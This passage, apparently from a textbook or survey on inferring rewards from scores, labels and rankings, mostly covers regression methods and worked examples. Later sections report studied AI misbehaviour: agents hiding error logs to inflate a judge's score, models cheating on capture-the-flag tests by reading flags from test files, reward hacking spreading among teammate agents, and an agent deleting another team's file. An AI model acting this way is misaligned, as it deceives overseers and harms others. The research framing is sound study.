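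When the runs meet this condition, scores distinguish between sets of weights that predict the same choices. At γ = 0.9, the weights (−1, −5, 10) and (−2, −6, 0) predict the same choices among the three routes, but a judge with the second set would score the routes −5.42, −6 and −7.4. Scores also determine the scale of the weights, because doubling the weights doubles every score.

These results depend on building the reward from a few features. If the reward can be any function of the move from one state to the next, some ambiguity remains. Skalse and colleagues prove that exact scores for every complete run determine the reward except for changes to the reward for moves that no run can reach, and potential shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state. Such shaping leaves every return the same. It can produce the earlier shaped reward, which gives nothing for arriving at the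 goal, so scores for whole routes cannot rule that reward out.

A judge who also scores parts of runs could rule it out, because the score for a single move is its reward. Scores for whole runs do resolve the ambiguity in the ferry example, because a run that ends at the north pier and one that ends at the south pier each get their own score.

### How much value scoring errors can cost

Burchfiel and colleagues bound the loss from planning with the estimated weights. Let δ be the largest error in any of the judge's scores, and let ε be the largest difference between a score and the regression's prediction of it. The learned policy's value then falls short of the best possible value by at most

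2(δ + ε)

provided that two policies lie in the convex hull of the scored runs. These are the truly best policy and the policy that is best under the learned weights. A policy lies in the convex hull if its feature expectations are a weighted average of the runs' feature sums.

To see why, take any weighted average of the runs. Its true value is the same weighted average of their true returns. Each true return is within δ of the judge's score, which is within ε of the regression's prediction, so the regression's estimate of the average is off by at most δ + ε. In the worst case, the estimate is too low by that much for the best policy and too high by the same amount for the learned policy.

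For the three routes with rounded scores, δ is 0.42 and ε is zero, so the bound is 0.84. This rules out route C, which would lose 1.98, but not route B, which would lose 0.58. The learner chooses route A and loses nothing.

Outside the convex hull, the possible error is larger. The eight-step walk's feature sums are 0.59 times A's, minus 3.69 times B's, plus 4.10 times C's. Ignoring signs, these multipliers add up to 8.4, so the error in the walk's value could be as large as 8.4 × 0.42 = 3.5, though the actual error is 1.9.

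The convex-hull condition can hold only if at least one scored run earned as much as the best policy earns on average. This is because the condition treats the best policy as a weighted average of the scored runs, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. The regression works without any good runs, but this guarantee requires at least one, whether it came from skill or luck. The observer can't fully check the condition, because identifying the best policy would require knowing the true weights.

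### Learning terrain from random walks

Burchfiel and colleagues tested the method on a satellite image divided into a 45 × 30 grid of 1,350 states. They labelled the squares by hand, with rewards of 10 for road, 1 for grass, 0 for dirt, −5 for shrubs and −10 for trees. Mixed squares received averages. A simulated judge scored each run by its return, usually with added noise.

The learner didn't see these labels. In the first tests it had five features for each square, which were estimates, based on the colours, of how much of the square was road, grass, dirt, shrub or tree. Each run started in a random square and consisted of random moves. Burchfiel and colleagues then computed the best policy for the learned weights and expressed its value as a share of the best possible value. They first raised all the rewards so that the lowest was zero, which means even a policy of random moves would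 score above zero on this measure.

| Test | Scored runs | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Judge can give only five different scores | 30 | over 0.8 |
| Random errors of up to 100% in each score | 9 | almost 0.8 |
| About 63,000 features, exact scores | 30 | over 0.88 |

The method worked well even with crude scores, partly because finding a good route needs less precision than finding the exact weights. The noise also suited the regression because it averaged zero and was as likely to raise a score as to lower it.

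In the third test, the learner had a huge collection of general-purpose image features and no indication of which ones mattered. Thirty scores can't determine 63,000 weights, so Burchfiel and colleagues used LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights:

ŵ = argmin_w ‖Mw − v‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁

This sets most of the weights to zero. The learned reward was good enough for planning, although there were far too few scores to identify the true reward. Results remained good with errors of up to about 12 per cent in each score and got noticeably worse beyond that.

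The last experiment tested whether the reward transferred to new terrain. Three simulated demonstrators travelled across the left half of the image. The first got permanently stuck whenever it entered trees, the second had an even chance of escaping at each attempt, and the third moved in a random direction half the time. All three also chose a wrong action a quarter of the time. The learner had no information about these problems and used the same 63,000 features, but its policy performed well on the right half of the image, where movement was reliable. Russell hoped for this kind of transfer when he argued for learning rewards instead of policies, although the two halves came from the same landscape and contained similar ground.

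### Choosing which runs to score

A learner can try to fill gaps in its data by producing runs with particular features, such as plenty of mud and little road, and asking the judge to score them. But Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding a policy with specified feature expectations is strongly NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. In each run, the policy picks a variable to satisfy a condition and later picks a value for that variable. The features cancel to zero only if these choices agree for every condition, so a policy with feature expectations of zero solves the puzzle.

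Burchfiel and colleagues state the result for policies in general, but the construction works only for deterministic ones. A policy that sometimes picks true and sometimes false can make the features cancel on average even when the puzzle has no solution. If the learner knows its transition probabilities, it can find such a policy with a linear programme over occupancy measures, like the one that Syed, Bowling and Schapire used to match a demonstrator. However, the judge scores single runs, and a single run of a randomised policy may have features far from that average.

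### How errors pass from scores to policies

El Asri and colleagues follow the error through each stage of the method. Let Δ be the amount by which the learned weights' average squared error in predicting scores exceeds that of the true weights. If μ is the feature vector of a randomly chosen run, then

Δ = (ŵ − w)ᵀ E[μμᵀ] (ŵ − w) ≥ λ_min ‖ŵ − w‖²

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of E[μμᵀ]. It is small when the scored runs hardly differ in some combination of features, so that a large error in the weights barely affects the predicted scores. The average squared error in the reward is at most λ_max ‖ŵ − w‖², where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of E[φφᵀ] over the states of interest. Putting these together gives

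average squared reward error ≤ (λ_max / λ_min) Δ

If road, mud and goal are equally common among the states of interest, the ratio is 45 for the three original routes. Adding the four shorter routes reduces it to 6, which is why they improve the estimate so much.

The next stage is from the reward to the policy. The average squared loss in value is at most

2(C* + Ĉ) / (1 − γ)² × (λ_max / λ_min) Δ

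C* and Ĉ measure coverage for the truly best policy and the learned policy, respectively. Each coefficient is at least 1 and grows when the policy often visits states that are rare in the distribution used to measure the reward error. If the policy visits a state that this distribution omits, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² appears because a small error in each step's reward adds up over the effective horizon. At γ = 0.9 this factor is 100, so even with perfect coverage the bound on the squared loss is 400 times the bound on the squared reward error. Like the other worst-case bounds, this one is far too pessimistic to predict how a particular learner will perform.

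With ordinary least squares, Δ is roughly proportional to σ²d/n, where σ measures the scoring noise, d is the number of features and n is the number of scored runs. Doubling the number of features therefore takes about twice as many scores to keep Δ the same. Because the bound applies to the squared loss, halving the loss takes about four times as many scores.

### When scores are better than demonstrations

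El Asri and colleagues checked these predictions on 50 randomly generated MDPs with 100 states and five actions. Each state had its own feature and a random reward between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, returns lay between 0 and 10. The runs came from a random policy and lasted about 100 steps on average. The simulated judge added noise with a standard deviation of 1 before rounding to a whole number. The learned policy's loss fell towards zero as the number of scored runs rose from 100 to 1,000. With 500 runs, the policy performed well when the noise was low and steadily worse as it increased.

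They also asked how good demonstrations would have to be for ordinary IRL, which doesn't use scores, to match score regression. The demonstrators acted optimally in some states and at random in the rest. The table gives the approximate share of states in which they had to act optimally for each IRL method to match score regression. SCIRL treats the demonstrator's choices as a classification problem.

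| Number of runs | Abbeel and Ng's projection method | SCIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | 40% |
| 500 | 80% | 55% |

The thresholds rise with the number of runs because more scores make the regression more accurate, while more demonstrations of the same quality contain the same mistakes. Anyone with a large archive of mediocre runs may therefore get better results by paying for scores than by applying IRL directly. These figures favour the regression because the judge's scores really were returns plus noise that averaged about zero.

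In *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) present a method that infers what users want from their behaviour and then redesigns a system to suit them. They used exact scores to find out how well the method could work with a perfectly known reward. In the most highly connected of their simulated systems, redesigning with the reward from score regression raised the users' expected return from 1.50 to 4.21. With a reward inferred by maximum entropy IRL from optimal but unscored behaviour, the return rose only to 2.45. They treat the 4.21 result as an ideal, because good scores are expensive to obtain in a real system.

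### A dialogue system trained on predicted ratings

El Asri and colleagues applied score regression to a system that arranges appointments by voice. They had 1,734 dialogues between a real system and real users, who each had a calendar to fill and rated the conversation from 1 to 10. They fitted a statistical model that predicted these ratings from the number of turns, the number of times the speech recogniser rejected what the user said, the recogniser's average confidence, and how well the task was completed.

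They then generated new dialogues between a simulated user and a system that acted at random, scored the dialogues with the model, and used regression to learn a reward. They trained a policy on that reward and compared it with a policy written by hand.

| Policy | Predicted score | Turns | Recognition rejections | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
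| Learned from 500 scored dialogues | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Learned from 1,000 | 8.42 | 4.9 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Learned from 1,500 | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Task completion here measures how well the chosen appointment suited the two sides, with the user's preference counting twice as much as the system's, not the share of successful dialogues. The learned policy finished sooner but produced worse appointments. The model predicts that users would like this slightly better overall.

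In this test, the same model provided both the training scores and the final evaluation, and no person scored the dialogues. The results show that regression can recover a reward good enough to raise the score that model gives, but not whether users would have preferred the shorter conversations, especially as the learned policy may produce conversations unlike those that people originally rated.

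### Scoring an agent while it learns

Later researchers have asked people to score runs during training, so that the judges see new behaviour as the agent improves. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used scores from 0 to 10 to train a neural network that gives a reward for each step. They turned each pair of scores into a preference for the higher-scored run, with more confidence when the gap was larger, rather than fitting the scores directly. If route A scores 5 and route B scores 4, the preference for A is 94 per cent, and a gap of five points raises it to 99 per cent.

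On four simulated robot tasks, their method received fewer than a third as many answers as PEBBLE, which learns from direct comparisons, and did at least as well. But each PEBBLE answer compared two 50-step clips, while each score usually covered a 300-step episode, so the judge may have spent about as long watching. In a test with human users, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated arm to press a button. To help users stay consistent, the interface showed them four earlier runs with their scores and let them revise those scores.

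Scores are often inconsistent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes them as more expressive than comparisons but often poorly calibrated, more likely to differ between judges, and sensitive to the order in which judges see the examples.

One response is to use less of the information in a score. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask people to put each run in a class, such as "good" or "bad". Their method assigns each class a fixed range of returns and pulls each run's predicted return towards the middle of its class's range. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, drop the ranges and use only the order of the classes. They repeatedly take one run from each class, rank the runs by predicted return, and adjust the reward to bring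 this ranking closer to the human one. If the ratings contain no mistakes, the best-fitting rewards are exactly those that give every higher-rated run a higher return than every lower-rated one.

In a study with eight people, who chose to use between 4 and 12 classes, agents trained on rewards inferred this way learned faster and reached higher returns than agents trained with White and colleagues' method. Using only the order makes the method less sensitive to how each person spaces their ratings, but it also discards any information in that spacing. In the three-route example, the weights (−2, −6, 0) fit the order A, B, C as well as the true weights do, so the observer again can't tell whether the traveller cares about arriving.

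Another response is to fit differences between scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares this with ordinary score regression when a judge scores several options in each situation. A judge may mark all answers to a hard question more harshly, regardless of their quality. Subtracting one answer's score from another's removes this shared effect, while ordinary regression may wrongly attribute it to the answers' features. But the differences can be noisier or contain less variation in the features. For linear rewards, Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better. Ordinary regression can do better when the shared effects are small.

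If a judge adds one point to every route, the scores become 5.58, 5.0 and 3.6. Regression on these scores gives weights of (−0.9, −4.9, 11), because adding (0.1, 0.1, 1) to the true weights raises every return by exactly 1. Fitting differences between scores removes the extra point, but it leaves only two equations for three weights and brings back the ambiguity about arrival. More routes to the goal wouldn't resolve it, since the same change in weights raises all their returns by 1. The observer would need a score for a run that never reaches the goal, such as staying at home.

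## When a score is not a noisy sum of rewards

Adding one point to every score changed the estimated weights by (0.1, 0.1, 1). If the judge records only whether the traveller arrived, regression at γ = 0.9 gives this same vector as the estimated weights. All three routes reach the goal, so each gets a label of 1, and the weights fit these labels exactly.

| Route | From road | From mud | From goal | Predicted label |
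|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.271 | 0 | 0.729 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1 |

Mud now has the same weight as road, so its cost has vanished, and both weights are positive. They fit because the steps before arrival earn exactly what the delay takes off the value of the goal. If the traveller arrives at time T, the discounts before then add up to (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), and so

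Σ_{t<T} γᵗ(1 − γ) + γᵀ = (1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ = 1

whatever T is. As T grows, the goal's share falls towards 0 and the share from walking rises towards 1. Wandering forever is therefore worth as much as arriving, and a learner with these weights has no reason to head for the goal.

This problem can't be detected from the fit, which is perfect. Burchfiel and colleagues' bound on the loss from score regression still holds, but it depends on the largest gap between a score and the true return. Here that gap is 3.58, for route A, so the bound is 7.16, which is more than the 1.98 lost by taking the worst of the three routes.

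One remedy is to stop discounting, since this judge doesn't care when the traveller arrives. With undiscounted feature sums, the same labels give weights of (0, 0, 1), and wandering gets no reward. Mud still has no penalty, which is correct because the judge ignores it.

Another remedy is to include failed runs. Suppose the traveller walks four stretches of road, gives up and gets a 0. The old weights predict 0.34 for this run, so they no longer fit. Regression on all four runs gives about (0.004, −0.17, 1.36), under which wandering along the road forever is worth only 0.04. Route B arrives early, which makes its discounted goal worth 1.22. The mud weight is negative because that brings the prediction back towards 1, not because the judge noticed any mud. Some failures don't help. A traveller who stays at home collects no features, so any weights correctly predict a 0.

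### Pass or fail

Pass/fail labels are common because it is often easy to check a finished job and hard to say how much each step contributed. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give the example of a robot folding clothes. They model the chance of a pass as

P(pass | τ) = σ(w·φ(τ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here φ(τ) describes the whole run. It can be the discounted feature sums μ(τ), but it doesn't have to be a sum over steps. With y = 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the estimated weights minimise

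−Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(w·φ(τᵢ)) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(w·φ(τᵢ))) ] + ½‖w‖₂²

Suppose a lenient judge passes each route with probability σ(G), where G is the traveller's true return, and a strict judge passes it with probability σ(G − 4).

| Route | Return | Lenient judge's pass rate | Strict judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.58 | 0.990 | 0.64 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.982 | 0.50 |
| C | 2.6 | 0.931 | 0.20 |

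Ordinary regression on the lenient judge's pass rates gives (0.05, −0.08, 1.18), which rewards walking. The logistic model does better because the log-odds of a pass, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the return. With enough labels, it recovers the true weights, (−1, −5, 10).

It takes roughly 1,800 labels per route to show with reasonable confidence that the lenient judge prefers A to B, but only about 100 for the strict judge, because labels are most informative when the judge could easily have gone either way. Chatterji and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness. The learner's total shortfall over N runs grows only in proportion to √N, so the average shortfall approaches zero, but the bound contains a constant that becomes large where σ is flat. That constant is about 100 for a return of 4.58, and it can grow exponentially with the size of the weights.

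The observer also has to include the strict judge's threshold of 4 in the model. Otherwise the weights shift to compensate for it, as they did for the extra point, and become (−1.4, −5.4, 6). If the threshold is unknown, the observer can't distinguish it from the reward for arriving using only routes that reach the goal.

The logistic model also fails on the opening example. With one pass for each route and no failures, the formula above gives weights of about (0.56, 0.46, 0.51). Road is worth more than the goal, and wandering along the road forever is worth 5.6.

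Pass/fail labels also change how an agent should plan, because a chance of passing isn't a sum of rewards. Suppose the agent can finish a run now or take an even gamble on gaining or losing 2. The gamble raises its chance of passing from 0.05 to 0.14 if its total so far is −3, but lowers it from 0.95 to 0.86 if its total is 3. The best action therefore depends on the total so far, even if the current state is the same.

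### Grades

Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend the model to grades from 0 to K − 1. Each grade i has its own weights wᵢ, and

P(grade i | τ) = exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·φ(τ))

The learner then tries to maximise the expected grade, which treats the step from 0 to 1 as worth the same as the step from 3 to 4.

The model doesn't use the order of the grades when it fits the weights, so it has to learn from the data that a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 0. The weights are also not unique, because adding the same vector to every wᵢ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Elahi and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, but it assumes that the data determine every weight. Setting one grade's weights to zero would remove this ambiguity. The bound also grows exponentially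 with the allowed size of the weights, and Elahi and colleagues replaced its constants with a simpler rule in their experiments.

An ordinal model treats the grades as ordered. It has one set of weights and a series of cut-offs, and a run's grade depends on which cut-offs its return exceeds. For three features and five grades, it needs 3 weights and 4 cut-offs, instead of the 15 weights needed when each grade has its own set.

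*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) applies ordinal regression to demonstrators whom an observer has sorted into ranks. The method finds the reward weights that leave the widest gaps between the returns of neighbouring ranks, with a penalty for any demonstrator on the wrong side of a gap. Castro and colleagues tested it on a 16 × 16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones, though the best policy did not reveal this. With four ranks of demonstrator, the inferred reward favoured the even rows, and the resulting policy performed at least 20 per cent better than that of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The ranks can also come from a measurement instead of a judge. For taxi drivers in Hangzhou, they used the share of the day that each driver spent without a passenger.

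### Judges who remember the peak and the end

People tend to judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its ending, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Psychologists call this the peak–end rule. A judge who averages the best and last moments gives every route a score of 10, because the goal is both. Regression then returns (1, 1, 10), which is the constant label again on a larger scale.

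If the judge averages the worst moment and the last one, the scores are 4.5 for A and 2.5 for both B and C. The estimated weights are (0.25, −2.2, 5.2). Road gets a positive weight because route C has an extra stretch of it and still scores the same as B.

The observer can fit this judge exactly with two features of the whole run, one for whether it reached the goal (weight 4.5) and one for whether it included any mud (weight −2). But a learner that maximises this score would have no reason to avoid a second mile of mud after the first. The score may match how the judge remembers the trip, but it leaves out the extra mud the traveller has to walk through.

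Scoring short clips relies less on the judge's memory, but people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that learned a reward for the video game Montezuma's Revenge from people's choices between clips. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and people presumably liked clips that brought the agent closer to it. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

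Suppose a judge scores only the last stretch of road on route A. Its reward is −1 and its value, which includes the goal that follows, is 8. A judge who gives the value a quarter of the weight scores the stretch 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 8 = 1.25. If this score is used as the reward, γ = 0.9 and the traveller can stand still, staying on the stretch forever appears to be worth 12.5 and moving on to the goal 10.25. The true return of staying is −10. Staying looks better than moving on whenever the value has more than about 22 per cent of the weight. Van Roy gives a similar example in which mixing value into reward even slightly produces the worst possible policy, if the final reward is large enough and rare enough.

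The observer can account for the judge's anticipation by assuming that the judge scores a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. The observer then learns both the reward and the value function from the judge's choices.

### Judges whose standards drift

Suppose a judge scores the routes in the order A, B, C and becomes one point more generous each time. The scores are 4.58, 5.0 and 4.6, so B now comes first and A last. Regression gives weights of (0.1, −0.32, 5.9). Adding more judges with the same habit won't help if they all see the routes in the same order. Shuffling the order for each judge makes the drift more like random noise, and rescoring one route at intervals shows how far a judge's standard has moved.

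Rankings avoid the problem if the judge compares the routes side by side, because a change in standards affects them all equally. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked runs. It treats each pair of runs in the ranking as a noisily rational choice and adjusts the reward to make the observed ranking probable.

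A ranking can also narrow down the reward much more than a single demonstration. Brown and colleagues measure ambiguity by the volume of weight vectors of length at most 1 that fit the evidence. If we know only that route A is best, 48 per cent of this volume remains. The full ranking A, B, C leaves 4 per cent and excludes, for example, the linear programme's weights of (1, −1, −1).

They prove that each random comparison halves the ambiguity on average, so seven are enough to remove 99 per cent of it. Real comparisons are not random in this sense, and ranking the same three routes again removes no more ambiguity.

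Brown and colleagues also developed D-REX, which ranks runs without a judge. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of randomness to the policy's actions, and ranks the noisier runs lower. A feature that becomes more common as the noise increases gets a lower reward. In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, the learner could do significantly better than the demonstrator. The method assumes that the demonstrator is much better than a random policy and that more noise makes performance worse.

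### Judges who see only part of the run

A judge who watches the traveller arrive, but not the journey, has to guess which route they took. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem in RLHF, where a person may see an AI system's answer but not the web pages or commands behind it. They assume that the judge evaluates a run by its expected return given what they saw:

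G_obs(τ) = Σ_τ′ B(τ′ | o) G(τ′)

where o is what the judge saw of the run τ, and B(τ′ | o) is the probability the judge then gives to the run having been τ′. An agent trained on these judgements learns to maximise G_obs instead of G.

Suppose route A is closed, but the judge doesn't know this and takes clean boots as proof that the traveller took it. If the traveller takes route B and arrives with dirty boots, the true return and the score are both 4.0. If they take B and clean their boots, the true return falls to 3.7 but the score rises to 4.58, so training on the scores favours cleaning the boots. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy gets a better score by increasing how much the judge overestimates its return.

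Training on scores can also cause overjustification, in which an agent gives up true return to correct a judge's underestimate. Suppose route A is open, but this time the judge can't see the boots and thinks all three routes are equally likely. The traveller takes A and scores 3.73, the average return of the three. Filming the trip would prove that the traveller took A but reduce the true return by 0.3, so the true return and the score would both be 4.28. Training on the scores favours filming, although the true return without it is 4.58.

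Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur whenever training on such judgements replaces an optimal policy with one that only looks optimal. The proof assumes that the same run always looks the same to the judge. Their examples involve an agent that installs software while a simulated judge reads its log. In one, the agent can hide error messages, and it learns to do so if the judge isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors. In the other, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the judge is too suspicious when there is no message, the agent learns to produce long logs, even though the judge would prefer not to read them.

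If the observer knows what the judge believes after each observation, the learning algorithm can account for those beliefs. In four simulated tests, standard training never found the best policy, while training with the correct beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine which policy was best. When two different runs always look the same to the judge, the judge's feedback depends only on the average of their returns, so no amount of feedback can show which run is better.

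The judge's beliefs are also hard to know in practice. Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but this is guaranteed only if the correct beliefs would determine the returns. If they would not, the observer can fully inspect some runs or try to get accurate information about the rest from the agent.

### A score designed for familiar situations

Engineers often write a reward function as a stand-in for what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat this designed reward as evidence about the true one, but only for the environments the designer had in mind. If w̃ is the designed set of weights, w the true set and μ̃ the feature expectations of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment, they assume that

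P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·μ̃)

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The designed weights affect this probability only through the behaviour they produce in training. If two designs would have produced the same behaviour there, the designer was equally likely to write either.

For example, a designer who has only seen roads might write the weights (−1, 0, 10), with no penalty for mud. In the three-route landscape, a robot that takes these weights literally gives route B a return of 9 and route A 4.58, so it walks through the mud for a true return of 4.0. A robot that uses inverse reward design takes into account that training had no mud, so any mud weight would have led to the same behaviour there. If it treats −10, −5 and 0 as possible mud weights, route B's worst-case return is −1. Route A returns 4.58 in every case, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes A.

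The exact calculation is difficult because it requires comparing w̃ with every other reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it with maximum entropy IRL. The robot works out how it would behave in training under w̃, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations from a person.

They tested the method on grid maps of grass and dirt, with lava added after training. Robots that took the designed reward literally entered the lava much more often than robots that allowed for uncertainty and planned for the worst case. The method also helped when the robot had two sensors whose readings matched in training but differed on lava, because the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors detected. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify the terrain, because it could mistake lava for a target.

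Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid anything new, including things the designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

### Selecting for high scores

Score regression assumes that errors average zero for any kind of run. This stops being true once someone selects runs, or trains an agent, for high scores. Suppose the true returns of a set of runs and the judge's errors both follow normal distributions, with variances σ_G² and σ_η². For a run that scores x points above average, the expected error is

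x · σ_η² / (σ_G² + σ_η²)

If the two variances are equal, a run that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. Scoring the selected runs again independently removes this bias. Rescoring doesn't help if the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first, and a trained agent may have learned to cause those mistakes.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the danger increases with the agent's ability. An agent that acts at random does little harm whatever its reward function, whereas a very capable agent can reach extreme outcomes that its designer never considered. They put a lower limit on how much information the designed reward must contain about the true one for such an agent to be safe:

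information ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V₀)

V† is the lowest acceptable performance, and V₀ is the performance of a capable agent that maximises an unrelated reward, both on a scale from 0 to 1. KL is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and V₀. The number p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. If V† is 0.5 and V₀ is 0.01, the designer has to supply about 2,300 bits when p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million bits when p is one in a million.

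This result assumes that knowing the reward for one outcome gives no information about the reward for any other. Rewards built from features break this assumption, because a single mud weight applies to every muddy route, so the limit may be much too pessimistic for them. But the mud weight is useless for an outcome that the features don't describe. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce good results.

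### How often agents cheat their tests

An automatic test gives an AI agent a score at the end of a task, usually a pass or a fail. The agent can pass by doing the task or by finding a way round the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Under the standard instructions, the models passed in 41.5 per cent of runs but solved the task honestly in only 26.1 per cent, so 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating. Some models looked up published solutions, and others read the flag from the testing system's files.

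The test correctly accepted the flags, but a pass doesn't show that the model had the skill or did what the designer wanted. A reward function fitted to these labels by regression would reward searching for published solutions.

The share of passes that are false varies, so an observer can't correct for them by assuming a fixed share. Kouremetis found that the strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although they made four models cheat more. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of all runs and 3.4 per cent of successful ones.

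The rate also depends heavily on the agent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, which a score that only measured free space would have counted as a success.

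Errors of this kind can also spread from one run to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with agents that could see their teammates' work. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent cheated. Scores from such a team may repeat the same error many times, so averaging them won't remove it.

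Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that adding hidden tests helped very little in detecting cheating on programming problems, but that a language model that reviewed the work was highly effective in clear cases. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to make the testing environment more secure reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, without making the agents less successful at their tasks. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on versions where an honest solution was harder to find.

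## When results depend on luck

Even with an honest agent and a faithful judge, results that depend on chance can mislead an observer. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 6 or a gamble that yields 10 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the safe option is the better choice. But an observer who rated each decision by its result would rank the gamble above the safe option half the time.

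Results are also weak evidence of what the agent wanted. An agent that gambles wins half the time, whether it values the prize at 10 or at 100. Once the observer knows that the agent gambled, seeing whether it won gives no further evidence of how much it values the prize. If the observer sees only the result, a 0 still shows that the agent gambled, which suggests that it wanted the prize.

### Two predictions for the same gamble

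The simple maximum entropy model weights each trajectory by the exponential of its return. An obvious way to extend it to chance events is to multiply this weight by their probability:

P(τ) ∝ P(chance events in τ) × exp(G(τ))

| Trajectory | Return | Chance | Weight | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 6 | 1 | e⁶ ≈ 403 | 3.5% |
| Gamble and win | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5e¹⁰ ≈ 11,013 | 96.5% |
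| Gamble and lose | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.004% |

This model predicts that the agent will gamble about 96 per cent of the time and win almost every time it does, which no agent could do with a fair gamble.

The causal model lets the agent act only on what it knows beforehand, so it averages over the chance event before taking the exponential. The action values are 6 for playing safe and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 for gambling, which gives

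P(gamble) = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁶) ≈ 0.27

The two models' predictions differ more as the agent becomes more reliable. If we double α, the first model predicts that the agent will gamble 99.9 per cent of the time, while the causal model predicts 12 per cent.

Gleave and Toyer explain the first model's error by moving the probability inside the exponential. Winning then has a weight of exp(10 + log 0.5) = exp(9.31), as if the agent could guarantee a win by accepting 0.69 less reward. This reduction depends only on the probability of winning, not on what happens if the agent loses. If losing gave a reward of −1,000 instead of 0, the first model would still predict that the agent gambles 96 per cent of the time. With the original payoffs and only a 1 per cent chance of winning, the gamble would be worth 0.1 on average, but the model would predict that the agent takes it 35 per cent of the time.

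### Misreading a cautious agent

Suppose the agent chooses as the causal model predicts, playing safe 73 per cent of the time. An observer uses the first model to infer the value of the prize from these choices, knowing that the safe option is worth 6 and losing is worth 0. To explain why the agent gambles so rarely, the observer has to conclude that the prize is worth only 5.7. An assistant that relied on this estimate would advise the agent to choose the safe option even over a guaranteed prize.

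The inference gets worse if the observer fits the model to the results as well as the choices. With only the value of losing fixed at 0, the best fit gives the safe option a value of 1 and the prize a value of 0. The agent wins and loses equally often when it gambles. In a model where agents can influence their luck, this happens only if the agent doesn't care whether it wins.

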